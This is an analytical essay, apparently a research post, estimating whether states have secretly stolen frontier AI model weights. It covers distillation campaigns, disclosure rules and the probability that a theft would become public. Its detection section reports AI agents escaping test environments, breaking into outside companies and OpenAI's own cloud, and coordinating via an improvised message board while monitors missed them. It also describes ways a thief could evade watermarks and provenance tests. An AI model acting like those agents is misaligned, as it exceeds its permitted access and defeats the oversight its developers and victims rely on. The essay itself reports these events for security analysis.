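The phrase "meant to keep on its own servers" excludes LLaMA and the Mistral model, which their developers had sent to other people. It also excludes files said to be Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model close to the frontier in July 2024. The files reportedly circulated online about a day before Meta released the model for anyone to download. Someone who counts these cases can reasonably say that frontier weights have already leaked, but would still have no example of anyone, let alone a state, breaking through the defences around a model that a frontier developer was trying to keep on its own servers.

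## Do states want the weights enough to steal them?

The absence of a known theft is evidence of good defences only if a capable state has tried to steal the weights. In the burglar-alarm formula, 1/(1 − qd), q now stands for the chance that a state has seriously tried, and d for the chance that outsiders would hear about a theft. Suppose d is 50 per cent, which is probably too high. If q is 90 per cent, the ratio is about 1.8. If q is 10 per cent, it is about 1.05, and if no capable state has tried, it is exactly 1.

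The phishing of OpenAI's staff suggests that somebody in China was interested in the company, but it doesn't show that a state has decided to copy terabytes of weights. No government has announced such a decision, so outsiders have to estimate q from what a state would gain, what it would risk, and what it can get more easily.

### What a state could do with a copy

The American government's behaviour gives some idea of what its rivals would want. Defense One (2026) reports that, under a June directive, US intelligence and defence agencies must form close partnerships with AI companies and give their personnel the most advanced models without delay. Chinese and Russian agencies can't expect such an arrangement with OpenAI or Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security ministry.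 A stolen model, used in secret, would serve the same purposes.

Running its own copy of a model would also let a state keep its requests private. Anthropic could read requests from a user analysing camera footage of one person's movements, whom it thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, and from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency. Both apparently believed they were using Chinese models, whose developers had secretly passed the requests on to Claude. An intelligence service that learned of this would have good reason to want a model on its own computers, though a Chinese model would do if it were good enough.

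Anyone can download an openly published model and train away its refusals. The benefit of stealing a model to use it without safeguards therefore also depends on how much better it is than the open ones.

Stolen weights are a poor source of training methods, as Banerjee argues. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief might learn the methods by asking the model. He also thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the methods.

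States have the strongest motive to steal unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic planned to use this "Model 2" only internally. thezvi reports that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. But on a broader index it was ahead by only about a month's normal progress, which thezvi suspects is an underestimate. Stealing it could therefore have been very valuable to a state trying to speed up AI research, but much less so to one that wanted a general assistant.

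### Reasons to hold back

A shortage of chips limits some uses of a stolen model more than others. A small team of analysts or hackers could get by with the fifteen or so chips needed to run a 2-terabyte model. Speeding up a country's AI research would take many copies running at once, which would be hard for a state short of chips. But the shortage doesn't clearly favour distillation over theft, because distillation requires training a new model before running it.

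Models also go out of date quickly, so a thief would have to steal again to keep up. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a stolen model was six months ahead of what the state could get legally, and copying it took the 200 days calculated earlier for a well-capped server, the advantage would be gone before the copying finished. If copying took 20 days, most of the advantage would remain.

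Copying the weights could also expose an intruder's access to a developer's network, and that access could be worth more than the model. An intruder who can read internal messages learns about new methods as the staff discuss them, while doing very little that would draw attention. Because developers would tighten their security after discovering a theft, Banerjee suggests that a state might have only "one chance", though he also thinks it may well have many. Like the hackers who reportedly lay low in F5's network, a state with access to an AI developer might wait for a model that justified the risk, and outsiders would see no more sign of the intrusion than if it had never happened.

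### The distillation campaigns

In the meantime, Chinese companies have a cheaper way to copy some of a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three of them of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (requests and the model's answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven companies and gave figures for five.

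| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges, at least | Period counted | Accounts | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | Not given separately | Data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | Hundreds | Data attached to requests matched senior staff's public profiles |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given separately | Request data, servers, and timing that fitted its product plans |
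| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Two pools, one of nearly 5,000 | Claude's reasoning went into training data for Alibaba's Qwen models |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Requests from Moonshot's customers reached Claude |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | Requests from DeepSeek's customers reached Claude |
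| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | Claude's reasoning was cleaned up for Zhipu's GLM models |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | Conversations from Xiaomi's own users reached Claude |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total, though some of that growth may come from better detection. The companies' totals cover periods of different lengths, so ranking them by total is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

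The other two companies in the September report used middlemen. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

Between the two reports, on 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. In the letter, it counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two Alibaba totals could count some exchanges twice.

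### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence. In February it said it had relied on internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and has asked Congress to penalise the companies.

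The US government broadly agrees with Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names five of the seven companies Anthropic named and adds another, StepFun. It also covers copying from OpenAI, Google and xAI models. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so their account may not be fully independent confirmation. It also contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

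China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry defending distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. That defense does not address the fake accounts.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which had not received a reply from Alibaba. The article quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Anthropic is also vulnerable to the charge of a double standard, because music publishers are suing it for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, which it defends as fair use.

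Whether distillation is theft matters little for estimating q. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, several Chinese companies wanted American models' capabilities badly enough to break the developers' rules. But breaking into a guarded network would take much stronger motivation than opening fake accounts, and the accused are companies, not intelligence agencies.

### Hiring and downloading

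A state or a company can also hire people who know how the models work. An engineer who moves to China can legally take general skills, and some illegally take more. A Beijing start-up offered Linwei Ding less than $180,000 a year, while RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for an OC4 operation. Hiring provides methods and experience rather than a finished model, but a country with enough engineers and chips may prefer that.

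Openly published models are even easier to obtain, but how well they substitute for restricted models is disputed. According to rud.is, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. But Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking skills shortly before releasing GLM 5.3, which suggests that Zhipu saw room for improvement.

These substitutes are linked. If Chinese models stay within months of the best American ones partly through distillation, stopping distillation would also make the free models a worse alternative to theft.

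### Does distillation mean that the weights are out of reach?

One could argue that nobody would run thousands of fake accounts if China's intelligence services could hand over the weights. The details of the campaigns give this argument some support. Several companies worked hard to obtain Claude's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer, which Anthropic normally shows users only in summary. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, to see which would reveal the full version. A company that had the weights could run the model privately and read all of its reasoning.

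Suppose a company would have a 90 per cent chance of doing this if it didn't have a model's weights, and only a 10 per cent chance if it did. Seeing the company do this would then be fairly strong evidence that it doesn't have the weights, with a likelihood ratio of 9.

It is much weaker evidence about the Chinese state. An agency that had stolen a model might keep it from private companies, because every additional user would make exposure more likely. If there was a 90 per cent chance that the agency kept the weights to itself, the chance of seeing the same behaviour after a theft would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.82, or about 1.1. (All these percentages are invented.)

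A high ratio would not show that the weights were well protected, since the state might never have tried to steal them. The distillers were also copying models that anybody outside the restricted countries could buy. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, the restricted models that would be more valuable to steal.

It is also unclear whether distillation is much cheaper than theft. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, and Alibaba paid ten times the running cost that RAND used, the output would have cost about $15 million, more than RAND's budget for an OC4 operation. Distillation is attractive mainly because it is more certain to produce something and failure has minor consequences. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. A state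 that bungled a theft could lose its access and face diplomatic consequences.

### If the easier routes close

According to rud.is, Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that developers may make theft more attractive as they shut out distillers and check their customers more carefully. These measures make it more expensive to use a model without safeguards, so stealing the weights looks better by comparison.

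In a simple model, a state should try to steal the weights if p(V − S) is greater than C, where V is the value of the weights to the state, S is the value of the best substitute, p is the chance that the theft succeeds, and C is the value of what the state would spend or risk in the attempt, including any foothold it might lose. Suppose V is 100, p is 20 per cent and C is 5. With a substitute worth 80, the expected gain is 4, which is less than C, so the state should not try. If better defences against distillation reduce the substitute's value to 60, the gain rises to 8 and theft becomes worthwhile. If the developer also improves its security enough to halve p, the gain falls back to 4. It therefore makes sense for developers to strengthen their defences against distillation and theft together.

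For an unreleased model, S is probably low already, because nobody outside can distil it or buy access.

The only example so far suggests that a distiller blocked from one model first looks for an easier one. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, after Anthropic's safeguards reduced the quality of what it got. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. But a company might do this simply because it can't break into Anthropic, and an intelligence service would have more options. The easier routes are also still largely open, and Anthropic described its newest defences against distillation as "not yet highly robust".

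### What US officials have said

American officials have spoken much more openly about distillation than about attempts to steal weights. The September advisory goes no further than saying that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the campaigns threatened to close the gap with American companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the agencies also thought better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities. Such gains would be a motive for stealing weights as well as for distilling models.

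States may have another motive for stealing weights. On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. The NSA called the threat significant and urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to stronger standards faster. In a joint statement with two other government offices, however, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, notes that the importance of the findings is unclear. An official declined to name the companies and said the discovery was different from one that Anthropic had published that week.

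Spies would want such a discovery because they already have material to use it on. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might steal the code-breaking algorithms from the AI companies. An algorithm could fit in a short document, however, so a spy could take it from a researcher's laptop without accessing the model servers. A state would want the weights only if it hoped to make further discoveries with the model. The warning therefore gives states a stronger reason to break into AI developers, but only a somewhat stronger reason to steal weights. It also came too late to be much evidence of what states had attempted before December 2026.

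Two days after the warning, a Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's account of the report covers how exposed the models were but does not mention an attempted theft.

### How likely is a serious attempt?

A state might try to steal the weights even if it values other targets more. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a frontier developer only has to be among a state's hundred or so most interesting targets. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very likely is. But many of those operations would probably aim at messages, methods and customers' data, for the reasons that favour staying quiet.

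Someone might therefore give a 90 per cent chance that at least one top state had seriously tried to enter a frontier developer's network by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance that, if so, it had also tried to steal the weights, which would make q for weight theft about 45 per cent. Both figures are guesses, and the second could easily be 20 or 80 per cent, which would put q between 18 and 72 per cent. q should rise as developers keep more of their best models to themselves, because a state can't buy, distil or download those.

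## Would a theft be noticed, and would the public be told?

The burglar-alarm formula also needs d, the chance that outsiders would hear about a theft. Outsiders would hear only if someone noticed the theft, someone who knew about it made it public, and enough time had passed for both to happen.

### What developers noticed in the summer of 2026

Outsiders can't watch developers trying to detect foreign spies, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced a comparable detection problem. During tests of hacking skills, their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody had meant the agents to leave the test environments, so each developer had good reason to want to know about the break-ins at once.

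A victim, Hugging Face, was the quickest to notice an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a weekend intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first theft of credentials from Hugging Face's servers to 11 July, so Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within five days of that theft. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about odd activity in its own network.

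OpenAI announced this on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Irregular, the testing firm whose environments Anthropic's models had been using, had also run tests for Google. In late July it told Google that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Rediff, 2026).

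| Whose agents | When the break-ins began | Did the victims notice? | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | April | No, in the case of the two that Anthropic had reached | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google's | May | Not stated | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, from the press |
| OpenAI's | 11 July, at Hugging Face | Yes, within five days | 20 July, from its own investigation | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |

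OpenAI's announcement led to both Anthropic's and Google's discoveries. Without it, the break-ins of April and May might still be unknown. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that Anthropic had found its cases "because they started looking for them", and that nobody knew how common such break-ins were.

Anthropic needed only a day to find the break-ins once it looked. Like Google with Linwei Ding's uploads, it already had the records but hadn't searched them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests, and only afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its sample, but a random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including any of the six,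 and a sample of 10 per cent about a 47 per cent chance.

### The warnings that OpenAI misread

OpenAI's case is the most relevant to theft, because its agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool. Axios does not list model weights among what they accessed.

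OpenAI had several chances to catch the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, fixed the faults it found and let testing resume, but its leaders did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another.

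OpenAI understood the problem only after the alert of 19 July, 54 days after an agent had first reached the internet without permission. Its tools and staff had detected many of the signs before then, but nobody had put them together. A human intruder could benefit from the same weakness.

### Why a spy is a different problem

These cases may make the developers look worse at detection than they would be against a thief. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so strange commands attract less suspicion there than on a server that holds weights. Anthropic says it had been strengthening its security since April but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It presumably watched its most valuable systems more closely. It has since added a monitor that stops a test and alerts a human if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, so its detection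 record from the spring is out of date.

In other respects, a spy would be much harder to catch. Gallagher and colleagues cite an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that OpenAI's agents issued thousands of commands, made mistakes and did not operate stealthily. The BRICKSTORM intruders, who did take care to hide, went undetected for more than a year on average. The developers also had transcripts of their agents' actions, often including the agents' reasoning, and they would not have these for a spy.

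The agents also had outside victims, one of whom raised the alarm. A thief who copied weights straight from a developer's servers might leave no sign in any other organisation's systems. In mid-2026, developers' monitoring could evidently miss or misread a conspicuous intruder for weeks, at least outside the best-guarded systems. A stealthier intruder would probably have had more time before being noticed, but how much more depends on the monitoring around the weights, which none of these incidents clearly tested.

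### Would a stolen model give itself away?

A developer that misses the theft might still recognise its model later, when the thief uses it. At least one security official at a leading developer seems to have relied on this. Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation coordinated with the State Department. Its technology chief, Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that, according to one insider, the official had told an AI worker the developer was unconcerned about Chinese theft because it had seen no models in China that resembled its own.

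This account is hearsay, since the official's words reached the newspaper through at least two other people. Gladstone did not name the developer, and the official may have put the point more carefully than was reported. Gladstone's team was baffled that anyone would expect suspected Chinese thieves to show off what they had stolen. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the mistake was to infer from a lack of Chinese results on public leaderboards (published rankings of models) that nothing had been stolen.

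Gladstone's reasoning was right, whatever the official actually said. If there was a 5 per cent chance that a state with a stolen model would have let a recognisable version appear in public by then, seeing no such model would raise the odds against a theft by only about 5 per cent (a factor of 1/0.95). The official's rule works no better now that Chinese companies publish models close to the American ones. Under that rule, those models would be signs of theft, but distillation and the companies' own research can explain them without it.

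Gladstone's larger claim also lacks public evidence. Edouard Harris said technology under development in the United States was "being stolen on a routine basis", but The Washington Times gives no example of stolen weights.

The attack on Hugging Face is a better test of whether victims can recognise a model from what it does. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack within hours, but it couldn't tell which model had been used, or even whether the model was commercial or openly published. OpenAI could connect the attack to its agents because it had been running them and held the records, which a developer wouldn't have for a stolen copy.

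### Testing where a model came from

Researchers have developed several ways to test whether one model derives from another. What these tests can prove depends mostly on what the investigator can access.

An investigator who has a model's files can usually tell whether it was copied from another model. Light retraining changes a model's numbers only slightly, so a retrained copy stays much closer to the original than a separately trained model would. A thief can disguise the copy by rearranging the numbers without changing the model's answers, but investigators can look for this. They would first need to get the files, perhaps from a leak or a seized computer.

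If investigators can only question the suspect model, they can compare its answers with the original's. Similar answers are weak evidence of theft, because a distilled model also picks up the original's habits. A planted response to a secret passphrase, as Banerjee suggests, is better evidence. Stolen weights would include that response, but a distiller who never typed the passphrase would probably not copy it. The thief might still remove the response by further training, or block suspicious questions before they reach the model.

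If a thief keeps the model private, investigators have only the output that reaches other people, such as a phishing email or a piece of malware. Developers can mark a model's text by making the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can detect. But the program that runs the model usually adds the mark, so a thief can avoid it by running the weights with a different program. Even text that clearly came from Claude wouldn't show that anyone had stolen Claude, since whoever generated it might have used an ordinary account or a stolen API key.

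These methods therefore help settle suspicions about a model that outsiders can examine, like the leaked Mistral model, but are nearly useless for discovering a stolen model that they can't. Suppose a test recognised 99 per cent of the stolen models it was used on, but thieves let outsiders use only one in twenty. Developers would then identify about 5 per cent of all stolen models, and a perfect test would hardly raise that figure.

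A secret theft would be more likely to be discovered through a defector, an intercepted message or an agent inside the thief's intelligence service. A government that learned of it this way would have to decide whether warning the developer was worth the risk to its source, and telling the public would increase that risk.

### What developers have to report

If the developer does discover a theft, at least four sets of rules could apply, but only the US securities rule is designed for prompt public disclosure.

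| Rules | When stolen weights require a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 |
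| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | If the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days from learning of the model's involvement | No incident report |
| US securities rule | If the theft is material to the company's investors | Everyone, through a public filing | 4 business days from deciding that it is material | The filing, unless the government delays it |

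SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Its definition mentions unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights only where this leads to death or bodily injury. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* likewise gives harm from unauthorised access as an example. If a state copied a model and used it for espionage, probably no one could trace an injury to the theft, so the developer could know about it and have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident.

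Even a report that the law requires stays out of public view. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports that employees make under the state's whistleblower rules, according to the clause reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the authorities may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A member of Congress might therefore learn of an incident that investors and researchers don't hear about.

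New York's legislature originally passed a broader law. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights could count as a safety incident under the RAISE Act's first version if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. A quiet theft by a state might well have met that test. The bill published by the New York State Senate shows that legislators replaced the text in 2026, before it took effect. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new version adopts some of California's key definitions but keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days. Developers will therefore have to report to New York sooner than to California, but probably about the same few incidents.

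IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the provisions that keep New York's reports confidential and require a yearly summary. These summaries could eventually be useful, since even a count of incidents without names would give outsiders more information than they have now. But if the theft of model weights counts as an incident only when someone is hurt, a summary that reports no thefts will be poor evidence that none occurred.

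The EU code, published in July 2025, is the most demanding of the four on stolen weights. It lists the exfiltration of weights (copying them out without permission) as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. A signatory that discovers a theft promises to send a first report within five days to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it does not promise to tell the public. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter that contains this promise, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act also legally requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities.

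### Investors and national security

The US securities rule requires a public filing, but only from companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These are chiefly companies whose shares trade publicly, including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies outside the rule, which would start to apply if they sold shares to the public.

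A covered company has to file only if the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The theft of a model would surely be material to a company whose value depends on that one model. Alphabet might argue that a theft was not material because it still had its model and its customers, and earned most of its income elsewhere. NXP similarly decided that the theft of its chip designs had done no material damage. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, but the four days it has to file start only once it has decided.

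The US attorney general can also delay the filing if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify 60 more, for a total of 120 days. The Commission can allow a longer delay after that. F5 waited 67 days after discovering its break-in to announce it, with the Justice Department's permission to delay. A state's theft of a frontier model would be an obvious candidate for such a delay, particularly if investigators were still watching the thieves.

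None of these rules was in force when OpenAI decided not to publicise the 2023 forum intrusion, and none would have required it to. They also don't help when a developer misses a theft, because no deadline applies until the developer discovers it.

### What developers tell the public anyway

A company can publish more than it has to. OpenAI told the public within a day of understanding what had happened in July 2026, and Anthropic did so within six days. To their credit, both published embarrassing details. But Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, and both developers had to tell outside victims, any of whom could have gone to the press. A developer that discovered a theft of its own weights would face less of this pressure to go public.

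Google, by contrast, learned of the May break-ins in late July but told the public nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Rediff, Google thought the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped after recognising its mistake. Google also said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the story on the day it appeared. A developer can apparently believe it has told everyone who needs to know while the public has no record of the incident.

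Under SB 53, a developer's explicit denial may be better evidence than silence that no theft has occurred. According to AI Safety Newsletter, the law forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. A developer that knew of a theft and denied it might break that rule, but one that said nothing probably would not. Someone who wants to know whether a model has been stolen should therefore ask the developer directly, and check whether the answer covers only customers' data or only one incident.

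### How long the news takes

Even if every theft eventually became public, most of the recent ones would still be secret. Suppose half of all thefts become public within 24 months, and a theft that is still secret has the same chance of being discovered and disclosed each month. Then the chance that a theft from t months ago is public by now is 1 − 2^(−t/24).

For thefts spread evenly over the past year, the average chance of being public is 1 − (24/(12 × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−12/24)), where ln 2 is about 0.693, or about 15 per cent. As a simpler check, the average theft in that group is six months old and has about a 16 per cent chance of being public.

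| Half of all thefts become public within | Share public now, if spread over the past year | Share public now, if spread over the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 46% | 76% |
| 12 months | 28% | 58% |
| 24 months | 15% | 38% |
| 48 months | 8% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The 24-month lag is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the lags in the eight older break-ins at technology firms ranged from about two weeks to about six years. Those cases exclude any break-ins that are still secret, so the true lag for weight thefts could easily be longer.

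Assuming a steady monthly chance that a theft becomes public is also a simplification, because investigations take time and a government may ask for a delay. If no theft became public in its first six months, but half still did within 24 months, the share of the past year's thefts that would be public by now would fall from 15 to about 5 per cent. If one theft in three never became public and the others did so at the original rate, the share would be about 10 per cent.

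If the chance that the public has heard of any given theft is about 15 per cent, a single theft during the past year would most likely still be secret. Even with five independent thefts, the chance that the public had heard of none of them would be about 43 per cent (0.845^5).

The problem is worst for the newest models, which states have most reason to want. If thieves had copied Claude Mythos Preview several times, at even intervals between its restricted release in April 2026 and December, we would expect the public to know about only 11 per cent of those thefts by the end of the year.

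## How much should the absence of a known theft change our minds?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model that its developer kept on its own servers. It is tempting to take this as a sign that the developers' defences work. Historians call this kind of reasoning an argument from silence, because it concludes that something did not happen from the fact that no record mentions it. Applied to model weights, the argument has five premises:

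1. If a developer's defences were weak, at least one capable state would have tried to steal its weights by now.
2. At least one attempt would have succeeded.
3. The victim or another outsider would have noticed.
4. The news would have reached the public.
5. The public has heard of no such theft.

The conclusion is that the defences are probably not weak. "Weak" means a determined top state would probably get the weights, and "strong" means it would fail. The fifth premise seems true. The other four are only probable, and the argument can fail at any of them.

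### Multiplying the four chances

Let t, s, n and e be the chances in the first four premises that a theft was tried, succeeded, was noticed and was exposed. Each assumes that the earlier steps happened, so e is the chance that the public hears of a theft that someone has noticed. If the defences are weak, the chance that the public has heard of a theft is tsne, and the chance of silence is 1 − tsne. If the defences are strong, there is no theft to hear about, so silence is certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of strong defences is therefore 1/(1 − tsne).

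This is a more detailed version of the burglar-alarm formula. The earlier version assumed that bad locks keep nobody out, which is the same as setting s to 1, and combined n and e into d, the chance that outsiders would hear.

The first factor, t, counts only serious attempts to steal the weights, not emails carrying recycled malware. For s, the thief has to get terabytes out as well as get in. For n, someone has to notice the theft, and that could be a supplier, a customer or a foreign intelligence agency. The last factor, e, depends on whether those who know are willing and allowed to talk, and on whether enough time has passed.

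Philosophers have analysed gaps in historical records in much the same way. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) describes Timothy McGrew's method, which multiplies the chances that an author noticed an event, that the author recorded it, and that the record survived. If all three chances are 0.9, someone who was 50 per cent sure that an event never happened should become 79 per cent sure after finding no record of it. If all three are 0.67, they should still be less than 60 per cent sure.

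Milstead applies this to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Papias, an early bishop, supposedly did not know the Gospel of John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions that Papias referred to it. This evidence is second-hand, so a reference by Papias would be known to us only if both men had noticed and recorded the relevant fact and both records had survived. If each of these six steps had a 0.6 chance, Eusebius's silence would raise a 50 per cent belief that Papias did not know the Gospel to only about 51 per cent. News of stolen weights could also be second-hand. An intelligence agency might learn of the theft and warn the developer, and an employee there might then talk to a reporter. A theft that can become public only in this way will probably stay secret, even if each step is more likely than not.

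McGrew treats his product as a minimum because news can also come out in ways the factors leave out, and the same is true here. The NSA's tapping of Google's links, for example, became public because a former NSA contractor leaked it, not because anyone had noticed it. Such leaks are rare, so the product is probably only a little too low.

### Two sets of numbers

The table shows two cases for someone who initially thinks a developer has a 30 per cent chance of being able to resist a top state.

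| Case | Tried | Succeeded | Noticed | Exposed | Chance of silence if defences are weak | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts mostly stay secret | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 95% | 1.06 | 31% |
| Thefts mostly come out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 42% | 2.4 | 51% |

In the first case, the four factors multiply to 0.0525, so the chance of silence is 0.9475 even if the defences are weak, and the ratio is 1/0.9475, or about 1.06. A belief of 30 per cent is equivalent to odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 1.06 gives 0.45, which is a probability of 31 per cent. In the second case, the product is 0.58, and the same steps give a probability of 51 per cent.

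Even the second case barely supports the conclusion that the defences are "probably not weak". Someone who was already 70 per cent confident that they were not weak would become about 85 per cent confident in the second case, but only 71 per cent in the first. If thefts mostly stay secret, two people who disagree about a developer's security will still disagree about as much after considering the absence of a known theft.

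The ratios assume that a developer with strong defences would never lose its weights, but it might occasionally. If one serious attempt in ten succeeded against it, the ratios would fall to about 1.05 and 2.2, so this simplification makes little difference.

### Which numbers fit the evidence?

The evidence favours the first case, mainly because of the last two factors. In the first case, n and e multiply to 0.15, which matches the earlier estimate of 15 per cent for thefts spread over the past year. That estimate assumed that half of all thefts become public within 24 months. In the second case, n and e multiply to 0.72. Even if thefts were spread over three years, half would have to become public within about seven months to produce a figure that high. Several known break-ins at technology firms took longer than that to become public.

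The earlier guess for t was 45 per cent, with a range of 18 to 72 per cent, which fits 0.5 much better than 0.9. Easier alternatives to theft, such as distillation, are one reason not to guess higher.

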